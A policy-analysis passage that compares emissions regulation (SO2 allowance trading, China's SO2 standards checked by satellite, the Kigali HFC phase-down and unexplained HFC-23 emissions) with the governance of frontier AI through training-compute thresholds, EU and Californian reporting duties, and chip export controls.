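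Individual plants varied widely around these averages. Illinois Power had planned scrubbers for its large Baldwin plant but bought allowances instead, after state regulators refused to approve the investment in advance. The Thomas Hill plant in Missouri spent $118 million converting to Wyoming coal. The sulfur content of its coal fell from 4.18 percent to 0.20 percent, and the new coal cost about two-thirds less for the same heat.

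Of the units that Congress listed for the first phase, 52 percent cut their emissions mainly by changing the coal they burned, which produced 59 percent of the reduction by 1995. Scrubbers, installed at 10 percent of the units, produced 28 percent of the reduction.

### Emissions, costs and compliance

Every first-phase unit had enough allowances to cover its emissions in 1995. Burtraw and Swift (1996) credited the penalty system with achieving virtually complete compliance without any enforcement action. First-phase units emitted 5.3 million tons that year, down from 9.7 million in 1990, while emissions from the power plants not yet covered rose by 12 percent. Emissions from all power plants fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though coal plants generated 25 percent more electricity.

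The cost in 1995 was about $836 million, or roughly $3 per American. Economists estimate that trading saved 15 to 90 percent compared with various conventional rules. The range is wide because nobody knows which rules Congress would otherwise have passed.

The benefits were much larger than the costs. Schmalensee and Stavins estimated them at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, more than 95 percent of it from people breathing fewer fine particles. Congress had mainly intended to protect lakes and forests, which recovered more slowly than expected.

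A lower limit made sense once the health evidence was available, but the law did not let EPA change the limit. The George W. Bush administration tried to tighten it through a separate rule in 2005, and the price of an allowance rose above $1,200. A court struck down the rule in 2008 because it let companies trade allowances between states without protecting the states downwind. The replacement rule restricted trading between states so heavily that an allowance sold for 56 cents in 2012.

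Later regulations and the decline of coal kept emissions falling. Coal plants emitted 96 percent less in 2023 than in 1995, but the trading program caused only part of that decline. In 2025, coal plants' emissions rose by 18 percent, to 705,000 tons, as the plants generated more electricity. That was less than a tenth of the 1990 law's limit, so the limit did not prevent the increase.

### Cheaper coal by rail

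Part of the early reduction would have happened without the program. Congress freed railroads to set their own rates in 1976 and 1980, and the cost of shipping Powder River coal to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Some plants switched to this coal simply to save money. Emissions from units that the program later covered were already falling between 1985 and 1993.

Schmalensee and Stavins cite an estimate that attributes about a third of the reduction in the program's early years to the railroads and two-thirds to the program itself. Figures that MIT researchers supplied to the Energy Information Administration suggest a smaller share for the railroads. Of the 3.9 million tons that companies cut in 1995, only 426,000 tons, or 11 percent, came from switches they would have made anyway. But that calculation uses 1993 emission rates as its baseline, so it omits any switching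 that cheap rail freight had caused by then.

The timing also suggests that the program mattered more than falling rail rates. First-phase units cut their emissions by 34 percent between 1994 and 1995, the year the limits took effect, while rail rates had been falling gradually for over a decade. Cheap freight did make the program less expensive. A law requiring a scrubber at every plant might have prevented companies from taking advantage of the lower rates.

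### Why a law took ten years

Members of Congress proposed many acid rain bills in the 1980s, but none passed. The costs would have fallen mainly on a few Midwestern states whose old plants burned high-sulfur coal. Power plants in Indiana emitted about 550 pounds of sulfur dioxide per resident a year, compared with half a pound in California. Some bills would have shared the cost through a national electricity tax, but western and northeastern states did not want to pay it.

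A few well-placed politicians were enough to stop the bills. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, led the Senate Democrats. In the House, John Dingell of Michigan chaired the committee responsible for air pollution and blocked every bill to amend the Clean Air Act, mainly because he feared stricter limits on cars. President Reagan opposed environmental regulation in general.

By 1990 the opponents were weaker. Employment in eastern coal mines had fallen by 43 percent in a decade. George Mitchell of Maine, where acid rain was a serious concern, had replaced Byrd as majority leader. President George H. W. Bush had campaigned as an environmentalist, and his staff adopted a trading plan from the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group.

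Allowances also gave the negotiators something to bargain with. Congress expected the allowances to be worth about $5 billion a year, and power companies would have fought an auction. Ohio, Indiana and Illinois got 200,000 extra allowances a year in the first phase. Another 3.5 million went to companies that installed scrubbers, which let them keep buying high-sulfur coal and so protected miners' jobs. The chairman of the Senate environment committee secured special treatment for plants in his state, North Dakota. For the second phase, the negotiators agreed to scale down nearly all allocations to fit a fixed total, so giving one company more allowances reduced other companies' shares and did not add to pollution.

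Byrd's proposal for generous payments to miners who lost their jobs failed by a single vote. The Senate passed its version of the clean air bill by 89 to 11, and the House passed its own by 401 to 21.

Congress never voted on the acid rain program separately, so it is hard to say how many of those votes the concessions won. Joskow and Schmalensee found that the states that mined and burned high-sulfur coal received fewer allowances than plausible simpler formulas would have given them. Schmalensee had helped prepare the administration's proposal, so he knew the negotiations well but was not a neutral observer. Free allowances probably softened the opposition, but the change of leaders in the Senate and the White House seems at least as important.

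### A satellite check on Chinese power plants

China also installed continuous monitors, and from the end of 2013 it required 14,410 companies to publish hourly readings. In July 2014, the limit on sulfur dioxide in existing coal plants' exhaust fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic meter in most of the country, and to 50 in heavily polluted and populous "key regions".

Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, checked the reports against readings from a NASA satellite. They had monitor data for 256 plants in four provinces. The satellite measures all the sulfur dioxide in the air over an area, whatever its source, so they narrowed the comparison to 35 plants that each made up at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometers. They then compared how the two measures changed after the deadline,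 allowing for season and weather.

| Region | New limit | Change in reported figures | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the country | 200 | −32.5 percent | −20.8 percent |
| Key regions | 50 | −51 percent | No measurable change |

(The paper calculates changes in logarithms, which overstate large declines. The 51 percent is closer to an ordinary fall of 40 percent.)

It is normal for the satellite readings to drop less, because other sources nearby did not have to cut their emissions. When the researchers kept only plants with at least 70 percent of the local capacity, the two figures were almost identical for most of the country. In the key regions, other power plants and factories could not explain the mismatch.

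The researchers suspected that some managers had falsified or left out readings. Reported compliance in the key regions also tended to improve after a few weeks of missing data. But companies may instead have shifted production to boilers without monitors, which would have let them evade the rules without falsifying readings. The key-region result is also based on few plants, and a real fall of up to about 18 percent could have gone undetected, though a fall as large as the plants reported would probably have been detected.

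If plants were misreporting, the practice was far from universal. Just after the deadline, plants in the key regions reported meeting the new limit only about half the time, so many were admitting violations. An earlier satellite study, *India Is Overtaking China as the World's Largest Emitter* (2017), estimated that controls had eliminated about 80 percent of the sulfur dioxide that China's coal would otherwise have released.

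Both countries had monitors on large, fixed sources, but the penalties differed. In China, the penalty for falsifying data had historically been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit, so a manager who could not comply had a reason to report false data. Satellites can expose some false reports, but only 16 percent of the plants in the study were far enough from others to be checked this way.

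### From sulfur to carbon

The same approach works for carbon dioxide from power plants. American plants in the acid rain program already report it, and NRDC's *Coal Pollution Spikes After Trump’s Free Pass to Pollute* notes that EPA publishes hourly figures for both carbon dioxide and sulfur dioxide. So anyone could see that the industry's carbon dioxide emissions rose by 4 percent in 2025, as E&E News' *Coal is booming. Here’s what it means for climate pollution* reported.

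Smokestack monitors are too expensive for small sources. The Energy Information Administration's figures for six power companies imply roughly $600,000 to $2 million per monitoring system. That was a minor expense for a plant emitting tens of thousands of tons of sulfur dioxide, but it would be absurd for a car or a household boiler. Governments can cover cars and boilers by regulating fuel suppliers, but that doesn't work for emissions from herds and cleared forests, which come from neither smokestacks nor fuel.

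Removing carbon is much harder than measuring it. A tonne of coal might contain 30 kilograms of sulfur and 700 kilograms of carbon. Burning it produces about 60 kilograms of sulfur dioxide and nearly 2,600 kilograms of carbon dioxide, more than 40 times as much. A modern scrubber removes at least 95 percent of the sulfur dioxide, uses less than 1 percent of the plant's energy and can turn the waste into gypsum for sale. Equipment that captures carbon dioxide uses far more of a plant's energy, and the company then has to store millions of tonnes of gas a year underground.

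Changing fuel also reduces carbon dioxide less than it reduces sulfur dioxide. The Thomas Hill plant cut the sulfur in its coal by 95 percent by buying from a different mine, but no mine sells low-carbon coal. Natural gas still releases more than half as much carbon dioxide as coal for the same heat. Coal companies could therefore survive the sulfur limits, and those in Wyoming gained customers, but a strict limit on carbon would threaten all of them.

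## The phase-down of HFCs under the Kigali Amendment

Chemical companies introduced HFCs in the 1990s as ozone-safe substitutes for CFCs, mainly for cooling equipment. Most HFCs warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In October 2016, governments meeting in Rwanda added them to the Montreal Protocol through the Kigali Amendment. Because HFCs are greenhouse gases with few producers, they are a useful test of how much the number of producers affects regulation.

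### What each explanation predicts

If CFCs were easy to control because few companies made them, HFCs should be easy to control too, even though they are a climate problem. But there are at least two rival explanations, which lead to somewhat different predictions. CFCs had workable substitutes, and HFCs also had the advantage of an existing treaty with a fund.

| Explanation | Agreement | Compliance | Cheating |
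|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Quick, because few governments have factories to protect | High at the factories | Rare at factories, more common among traders |
| Available substitutes | Supported by companies with a replacement to sell | Slow where replacements cost more or work badly | Smuggling where legal HFCs are expensive |
| Existing treaty and fund | Broad, including countries that make no HFCs | High for production and trade, which the treaty already measures | Worst for emissions, which it has rarely measured |

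### Who makes HFCs

Production is extremely concentrated by country. Among developing countries, only China, India and North Korea make HFCs, according to TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) puts world production in 2024 at 1,492 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, with developing countries making 1,347 million. Subtracting India's 68 million and North Korea's 0.7 million leaves about 1,278 million for China, or 86 percent of the world total. (TEAP's own table gives China about 1,530 million, which cannot be right if the world total is.)

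HFC production is concentrated in China, and its Herfindahl-Hirschman index by country is about 7,400. No country had a comparable share of CFC production. HFC production is less concentrated by company. When the United States began rationing HFC production in 2022, five companies received allowances to make them. China divides its quota among a few dozen companies, the largest of which, Juhua, has more than a third. The world probably has somewhat more HFC makers than the two dozen companies that made CFCs, but China regulates most of them.

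### How the limits work

The amendment limits HFCs by their effect on the climate, not their weight. North Korea reported making 357 tonnes of HFC-134a in 2021. Each tonne of that gas counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide under the treaty, for a total of 357 × 1,430 = 510,510 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The same weight of HFC-32, which many newer air conditioners use, counts as 240,975 tonnes. A company can therefore stay under its limit by switching to an HFC that causes less warming, without reducing the amount it produces.

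Governments set four schedules for cutting HFCs relative to a baseline. A country's baseline is its average HFC use or production in certain years plus a share of its earlier baseline for HCFCs, the other main replacements for CFCs.

| Group | HFC years in baseline | Share of HCFC baseline added | First limits | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most rich countries | 2011–2013 | 15 percent | 10 percent cut in 2019, 40 percent in 2024 | 85 percent in 2036 |
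| Russia and four other former Soviet states | 2011–2013 | 25 percent | 5 percent cut in 2020, 35 percent in 2025 | 85 percent in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | 65 percent | Freeze in 2024, 10 percent cut in 2029 | 80 percent in 2045 |
| Ten hot countries, including India and Saudi Arabia | 2024–2026 | 65 percent | Freeze in 2028, 10 percent cut in 2032 | 85 percent in 2047 |

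The ten hot countries got more time because some substitutes worked less well in extreme heat. Only one of them, India, makes HFCs, so the delay had more to do with people who use air conditioners than with producers.

China's limit on HFC production is very loose. Production rose by 30 percent between 2020 and 2022, the baseline years, to a record 1,581 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and then fell. Growing demand may explain part of the rise, but Chinese companies also had an obvious incentive to overproduce, because they knew their future quotas would depend on what they made in those years. With the HCFC share added, China's baseline came to 1,853 million tonnes, well above its record production. The limit will still be above that record after the first cut in 2029. The 30 percent cut due in 2035 will lower it to 1,297 million tonnes, which is still slightly more than China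 made in 2024.

China's HFC production was a cumulative 1.185 billion tonnes below its treaty limits, according to a Chinese ministry statement in Legal Daily's *纪念《〈关于消耗臭氧层物质的蒙特利尔议定书〉基加利修正案》通过十周年暨2026年国际保护臭氧层日纪念大会成功召开* (2026). If that total covers 2024 and 2025, China could have reported nearly half of it even if it had produced HFCs at its record level in both years.

China set tighter quotas than the treaty required. For 2025 it allotted 1,464 million tonnes to eleven common HFCs. CHEAA, the Chinese appliance makers' association, reported that HFC prices rose steadily in 2024 and 2025, and that the government raised the 2026 quota to relieve appliance makers. The quotas let existing producers charge more, which is consistent with Stigler's account of regulation.

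### Why American producers wanted limits

In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which requires an 85 percent cut in HFC production and consumption by 2036. The act had the support of the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, the renamed lobby that DuPont had helped found in 1980 to resist CFC rules. In September 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27, although in 1997 it had voted 95 to 0 against a treaty like the Kyoto Protocol.

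The largest HFC producers had a replacement to sell. Honeywell and DuPont had developed HFO-1234yf, a refrigerant for car air conditioners that breaks down within weeks and so hardly warms the climate. They held important patents on it, and it cost many times as much as HFC-134a. By then HFC-134a was a cheap commodity, and American producers were complaining that Chinese companies sold it below cost. Limits on HFCs would push customers toward a product with far fewer competing manufacturers.

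In 2015 EPA barred HFCs from several uses. Two HFC makers with weaker patent positions, Mexichem Fluor and Arkema, sued to overturn the rule. Honeywell and Chemours, the company DuPont had created from its refrigerant business, joined the case on EPA's side. The products each company had to sell next explain this split fairly well. The number of producers can't explain it, because all four companies belonged to the same small industry.

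In 2017 the court ruled that EPA could not use its existing powers to make companies replace HFCs they had already adopted. The producers who wanted federal limits then needed a new law. A law would also benefit companies without strong patents by restricting imports and giving existing producers allowances. Staying out of the amendment would have become costly too, because members must stop trading HFCs with non-members in 2033.

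### Ratification and compliance

By mid-November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). They include every large HFC producer. Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, two of the hot countries with a later phase-down schedule, joined in 2025 (IIR, *Looking back on 2025*).

Nearly all members have met their limits so far. The Ozone Secretariat's draft anniversary review, *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), reports that only one rich country missed its first targets. Among the 136 countries that had sent data for 2025 by late August, Mali, Mongolia and Samoa, none of which makes HFCs, had exceeded their HFC limits. Their combined excess was about 1.2 million tonnes, less than a thousandth of world production. Nearly all of it came from Mali, which says its baseline was wrong because it had underreported earlier use.

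World HFC production peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the final version of the Ozone Secretariat's review, *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Rich countries' output in 2024 was 74 percent below their baseline, a much larger cut than the treaty required. Some of that decline reflects production moving to China, since rich countries still used about twice as much HFC as they made.

The Multilateral Fund has approved plans for cutting HFCs in 91 developing countries. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the fund's next three years, nearly half of it left over from earlier. This was far below TEAP's lowest estimate of the fund's needs, $1.2 billion. TEAP thought $2 million for planning would be enough for HFC factories, because China and India were already far below their limits.

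### The weaker American rules of 2026

The AIM Act also lets EPA restrict which HFCs companies may put in new equipment. In May 2026 the agency loosened the restrictions it had adopted in 2023. From 2027 until 2032, EPA's *Final Rule* (2026) lets new supermarket systems use refrigerants with up to 1,400 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, up from an earlier limit of 150 or 300 times. The rule also lets contractors keep installing home air conditioners made before 2025 until stocks run out.

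Resnick reports in *EPA Delays HFC Refrigeration Deadlines, Scraps R-410A Installation Cutoff* that EPA estimated the changes would add 68.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent between 2026 and 2050, an average of less than 3 million tonnes a year. NRDC challenged the rule in court in July with its *Petition for Review* (2026).

EPA's *Petitions for Reconsideration of the Technology Transitions 2023 Final Rule* lists changes that Chemours and several trade groups, including the Alliance, had requested. Companies that wanted a limit on the supply of HFCs evidently opposed some restrictions on their use.

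The schedule for cutting HFC supply has not changed. The limit falls from 60 percent of the baseline to 30 percent in 2029, and supermarkets and builders that put off switching will then have to compete for much less HFC. The administration kept this schedule even though it has reversed much of American climate policy. One likely reason is that Congress wrote the schedule into law with the producers' support.

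### Paying factories to burn HFC-23

Most HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for non-stick plastics. Factories make HCFC-22 by replacing two of the three chlorine atoms in chloroform with fluorine. In a few percent of the molecules, fluorine replaces all three, which produces HFC-23. One kilogram of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century, according to IGSD's *HFC-23 and China Policy Brief* (2024).

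Factories can burn the gas cheaply. The Multilateral Fund agreed to cover running costs of $1.40 a kilogram in Argentina and $3.28 in Mexico, or about 10 and 22 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent.

The first large attempt to deal with HFC-23 paid far more than that. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, rich countries could meet part of their targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. Nineteen HCFC-22 plants, 11 of them in China, earned credits for burning HFC-23. Each tonne burned earned 11,700 credits, based on the gas's warming effect as then estimated.

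A plant that made 1,000 tonnes of the refrigerant HCFC-22 and sold it for €1 a kilogram would earn €1 million. If it also burned 30 tonnes of HFC-23 produced as waste, it would get 351,000 credits. At €5 each, they would bring in almost €1.8 million, more than the refrigerant. Using real figures, the legal scholar Michael Wara calculated in 2007 that producers could earn nearly twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. He also estimated that buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for reductions that would have cost less than €100 million if governments had paid for the equipment.

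The United Nations had tried to stop factories from making more HFC-23 for the credits. Only existing plants qualified, and the rules capped how much HFC-23 could earn credits. In 2011 Lambert Schneider found that some plants had still generated more HFC-23 per tonne of refrigerant when they could claim credits for it than when they could not. A later study by Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found stronger evidence of this in Russia, where plants belonged to a similar scheme. After the limits on credits there ended, the plants produced more waste gas than ever before.

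The payments still reduced emissions for a time. Air measurements reported in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) show that world emissions fell from 13,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009. Then new plants opened that could not earn credits, and in 2013 the European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market. Once payments ended, the credits no longer gave factories a reason to burn the gas. By the end of 2014, no plant was reporting destruction under the scheme, and emissions had climbed to 14,500 tonnes.

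### Ten thousand tonnes that nobody can explain

China and India then promised to eliminate most of the HFC-23 emissions. China reported cutting its emissions by 45 percent in 2015, 93 percent in 2016 and 98 percent in 2017. India ordered its producers to burn all their HFC-23 from October 2016. Stanley and colleagues calculated that world emissions should have fallen by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017. Air measurements showed that emissions had risen slightly instead, and in 2018 they reached 15,900 tonnes, the highest level recorded until then.

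*Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) extended the measurements to 2023, and TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) extended them to 2024. Since 2020, the amendment has required members to destroy the by-product HFC-23 as far as practicable.

| Year | Emissions implied by reports and known sources (tonnes) | Emissions measured from the air (tonnes) |
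|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,400 | about 14,900 |
| 2021 | 2,800 | 15,500 |
| 2024 | 1,500 to 3,500 | 14,000 |

The gap of roughly 10,000 tonnes a year has the same warming effect as about a tenth of the world's HFC production. Yet the known sources are few, with countries reporting on only about 50 plants. In 2024, China reported emissions of 938 tonnes from its 23 plants, and the United States reported 57 tonnes from its 10. India reported none from its five plants in 2023.

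Part of the unreported HFC-23 comes from eastern China. The station on Jeju that helped locate the illegal CFC-11 also measures HFC-23. Adam and colleagues estimated that eastern China alone emitted 3,500 tonnes more in 2021 than the whole country reported, and 4,300 tonnes more in 2022. That was about a third of the worldwide gap between estimated and reported emissions. Emissions there had fallen since 2018, which suggests that some plants were burning more of the gas, but not nearly as much as China reported.

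The rest, about 8,300 tonnes in 2023, came from outside eastern Asia and is harder to locate because the existing stations can't detect emissions from India or Russia. Russia reported about 1,100 tonnes for 2021 to the UN climate convention but zero to the Ozone Secretariat. TEAP notes that countries use different methods for the two reports, and that some don't subtract the gas they destroy when they report to the climate convention.

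Secret factories are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If 2.5 percent of a plant's output turned into HFC-23, producing 10,000 tonnes of it a year would take 400,000 tonnes of HCFC-22. Countries reported making 947,000 tonnes worldwide in 2017. TEAP also looked for other sources, such as the production of non-stick plastics, and found that they probably add between 500 and 2,500 tonnes. It could not explain the remainder and questioned whether countries' reports were complete. The simplest explanation is that known plants are releasing gas their operators say they destroy, though nobody has shown which plants.

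A factory that burns HFC-23 pays for the fuel and maintenance and no longer earns anything from doing so. Its government relies mostly on the factory's own records to know how much HFC-23 escaped. Better measurement would not be very expensive because there are so few plants. Monitors for American power plants cost at most about $2 million each in the 1990s, and at that price equipping 50 plants would cost $100 million.

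Governments have been reluctant to press one another on HFC-23, which caused some of the most heated discussions at the treaty's 2024 meeting, according to IISD. In November 2026, they encouraged members to share air measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis, the Ozone Secretariat reported. They could not agree on how to set up new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

### Smuggling into Europe and the United States

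HFC smuggling resembles the CFC black market of the 1990s. The European Union began rationing HFCs in 2015, several years before the Kigali limits took effect. In 2018 it cut supply to 63 percent of the earlier level, and the prices of common refrigerants rose several-fold. Chinese factories could still legally make these gases and sell them cheaply to countries bordering the EU, such as Turkey and Ukraine.

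The Environmental Investigation Agency compared European customs records with the 2018 HFC quota and found that recorded imports exceeded it by about 16 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 16 percent. This method detects imports above the quota only if customs officers recorded them, so it misses gas that was smuggled in undeclared.

A study for the European producers' association instead compared China's recorded exports with European countries' recorded imports. It also counted unusual increases in shipments to neighboring countries, assuming that some of the gas went on to the European Union. Its estimate for the same year was as high as 34 million tonnes, about a third of the quota. That is an upper limit, because neighboring countries may have used much of the gas themselves. Like DuPont and ICI with CFCs, the producers also had a commercial interest in drawing attention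 to smuggling.

In 2022, the first year of rationing, American officials stopped illegal HFC shipments equivalent to nearly 900,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2024 prosecutors brought their first criminal case under the AIM Act, against a California man accused of driving refrigerants across the border from Mexico and selling them online. American figures cover only the shipments officials caught, and they are a poor guide to total smuggling because a rise in seizures can mean either more smuggling or better inspections.

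### Which predictions held

The negotiations took seven years, longer than the concentration of HFC production would suggest. Because China dominated production, no deal could work without it, and the one it accepted set limits above its record output. This is weak evidence that a single large producer is easy to regulate, and it may instead show that such a producer can get generous terms.

The explanation based on substitutes fits the phase-down better than the one based on few producers. Honeywell and Chemours supported limits that rivals without the same patents opposed, and hot countries got more time because replacements worked badly there. Smuggling grew in Europe when prices rose, as both explanations would predict.

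The existing Montreal Protocol also helped, because countries already had officials who knew how to license and report imports. Almost 90 percent of its members have ratified the Kigali Amendment, and most of those make no HFCs. The protocol's long experience regulating production and trade was less useful for HFC-23, which has to be measured where it escapes.

HFC-23 is the strongest evidence against using the number of sources to judge how easy a gas is to regulate. About 50 plants are known to produce it, and preventing its emission costs cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, yet governments still do not know where most of the gas comes from.

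We can't fully separate the explanations by looking at HFCs, because they had few producers, a treaty limiting production, and available substitutes all at once. Few companies make sulfur hexafluoride, an even stronger greenhouse gas that insulates electrical switchgear, but no treaty limits its production, and power companies long had no good substitute for high-voltage equipment. Its emissions have kept rising, which suggests that having few producers is not enough. Because it lacked both a treaty and a good substitute for decades, we can't tell from its case which would have made the larger difference.

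## Frontier AI developers and chip makers

Developers train an advanced AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on thousands of specialized chips. The supply chain for this computing capacity, usually called compute, starts with one Dutch company and ends with more than a billion users. Its earlier stages are more concentrated than CFC production was. But a finished model is a computer file, so anyone who has it can copy it.

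### How many actors there are at each layer

| Layer | Main actors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML | 1 |
| Factories that make advanced AI chips | TSMC, with Samsung and China's SMIC well behind | 1 dominant |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 3, plus Chinese newcomers |
| AI chip designers | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | 5 large ones |
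| Owners of AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 5 with 71 percent of the total |
| Frontier AI developers | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | 5, or about a dozen by a looser test |
| Firms that adapt open-weight models | Airbnb, DoorDash and many others | Unknown, probably many thousands |
| Users | | More than a billion |

The number of frontier AI developers depends on how one defines "frontier". *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates how much compute the five largest American developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100 equivalents and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, used 615,000. The five developers' shares of their combined total give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,200, somewhat below the 2,600 of the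 American CFC-11 market. The true figure is lower because this calculation leaves out all other developers, including the Chinese ones.

A looser test is to count every developer that has trained a model above the European Union's legal threshold. By around mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 such models from 12 developers, including China's ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei, France's Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

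Ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI calculated that the five largest owners had 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use from these companies and a few others. A regulator could therefore learn about a large training run from the company that owns the chips as well as from the developer renting them.

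The layers of the AI supply chain down to the developers resemble the CFC producers in number, and ASML's position resembles that of Innospec when it was the last maker of lead additive. AI users resemble drivers in number. Firms that adapt open-weight models fit neither group. They are as numerous as the factories that bought CFCs, but each has the complete model and can modify it and pass it on, whereas a refrigerator factory could not make more CFCs from the ones it bought.

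### Laws that start from training compute

Legislators have used thresholds for training compute to try to regulate the few frontier developers without naming them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's September 2025 law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

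Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training compute. Text is divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) takes part in about six operations, two to make a prediction and four to correct it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens:

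6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The model is therefore almost four times over the European threshold, and at a little over a third of the Californian one.

Most leading developers no longer publish these numbers, so outsiders can only infer a model's compute from its test scores. When Epoch AI checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 8 × 10²⁴ could easily be on either side of the European threshold. For reasons like this, Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models. Regulators have the legal power to ask developers for the numbers, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that none has an independent technical way to check the answers or detect undisclosed training runs. They depend on developers much as governments in the 1980s depended on CFC makers for their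 figures.

A fixed threshold also covers more developers every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Regulators could instead cover only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But models would drop out of regulation without becoming any less capable. If the largest run grew from 5 × 10²⁶ operations to 5 × 10²⁷, a model trained with 10²⁶ would no longer be covered.

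### What the reporting duties have achieved

European rules require developers above the threshold to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

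The small number of developers makes this job feasible for a small office. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. That is three people for each of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, far more than EPA had for each company that reported on leaded gasoline. But judging whether a model is dangerous is much harder than adding up grams of lead, and the developers can pay their experts far more than the Commission can pay its staff.

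*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what they had changed since. In an open letter, three policy groups, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, including evaluating models, removing them from the market and fining their developers. The groups also complained that the most demanding duties rest on the developers' own declarations.

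California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York adopted a similar law with a 72-hour deadline in December 2025. These laws have produced documents that outsiders can compare, but the laws don't set a maximum level of risk. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

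Some proposals would ration compute instead of just counting it. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests tradable permits, with the number a developer needs depending on risk. Sulfur dioxide trading worked with 61 companies in its first phase. A permit market with five large buyers would be easier to supervise, but also easier for one rich developer to corner. The government would also need a measure of risk as reliable as the smokestack monitors used for sulfur dioxide.

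### Controls on chips

The strongest rules aimed at the few suppliers apply to chips. In October 2022 the United States barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It later closed gaps in the rules and extended them to high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the real target of the controls is advanced AI, which needs huge numbers of chips.

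Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the controls have greatly limited China's supply. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of the country's largest AI sites. They counted the cooling units outside the buildings and estimated how much heat these could remove, which gave the power available to the computers, about 286 megawatts. They inferred from Huawei's chip sales which chips were inside. They estimated that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Nearly all of this comes from about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each equal to 0.76 of an H100. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times the central estimate and about eight times the top of the range.

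Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce only about 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Memory is a large part of the problem. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, for about 99 times as much compute in total. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would have 11 times as much memory as before but still produce only 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

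The controls can keep Chinese developers well behind the leaders and still leave them able to build models above the thresholds in American law. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40 percent of that in training. If all of Horinger's chips worked on one model at that rate, they would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. Colossus 2 would need less than three days.

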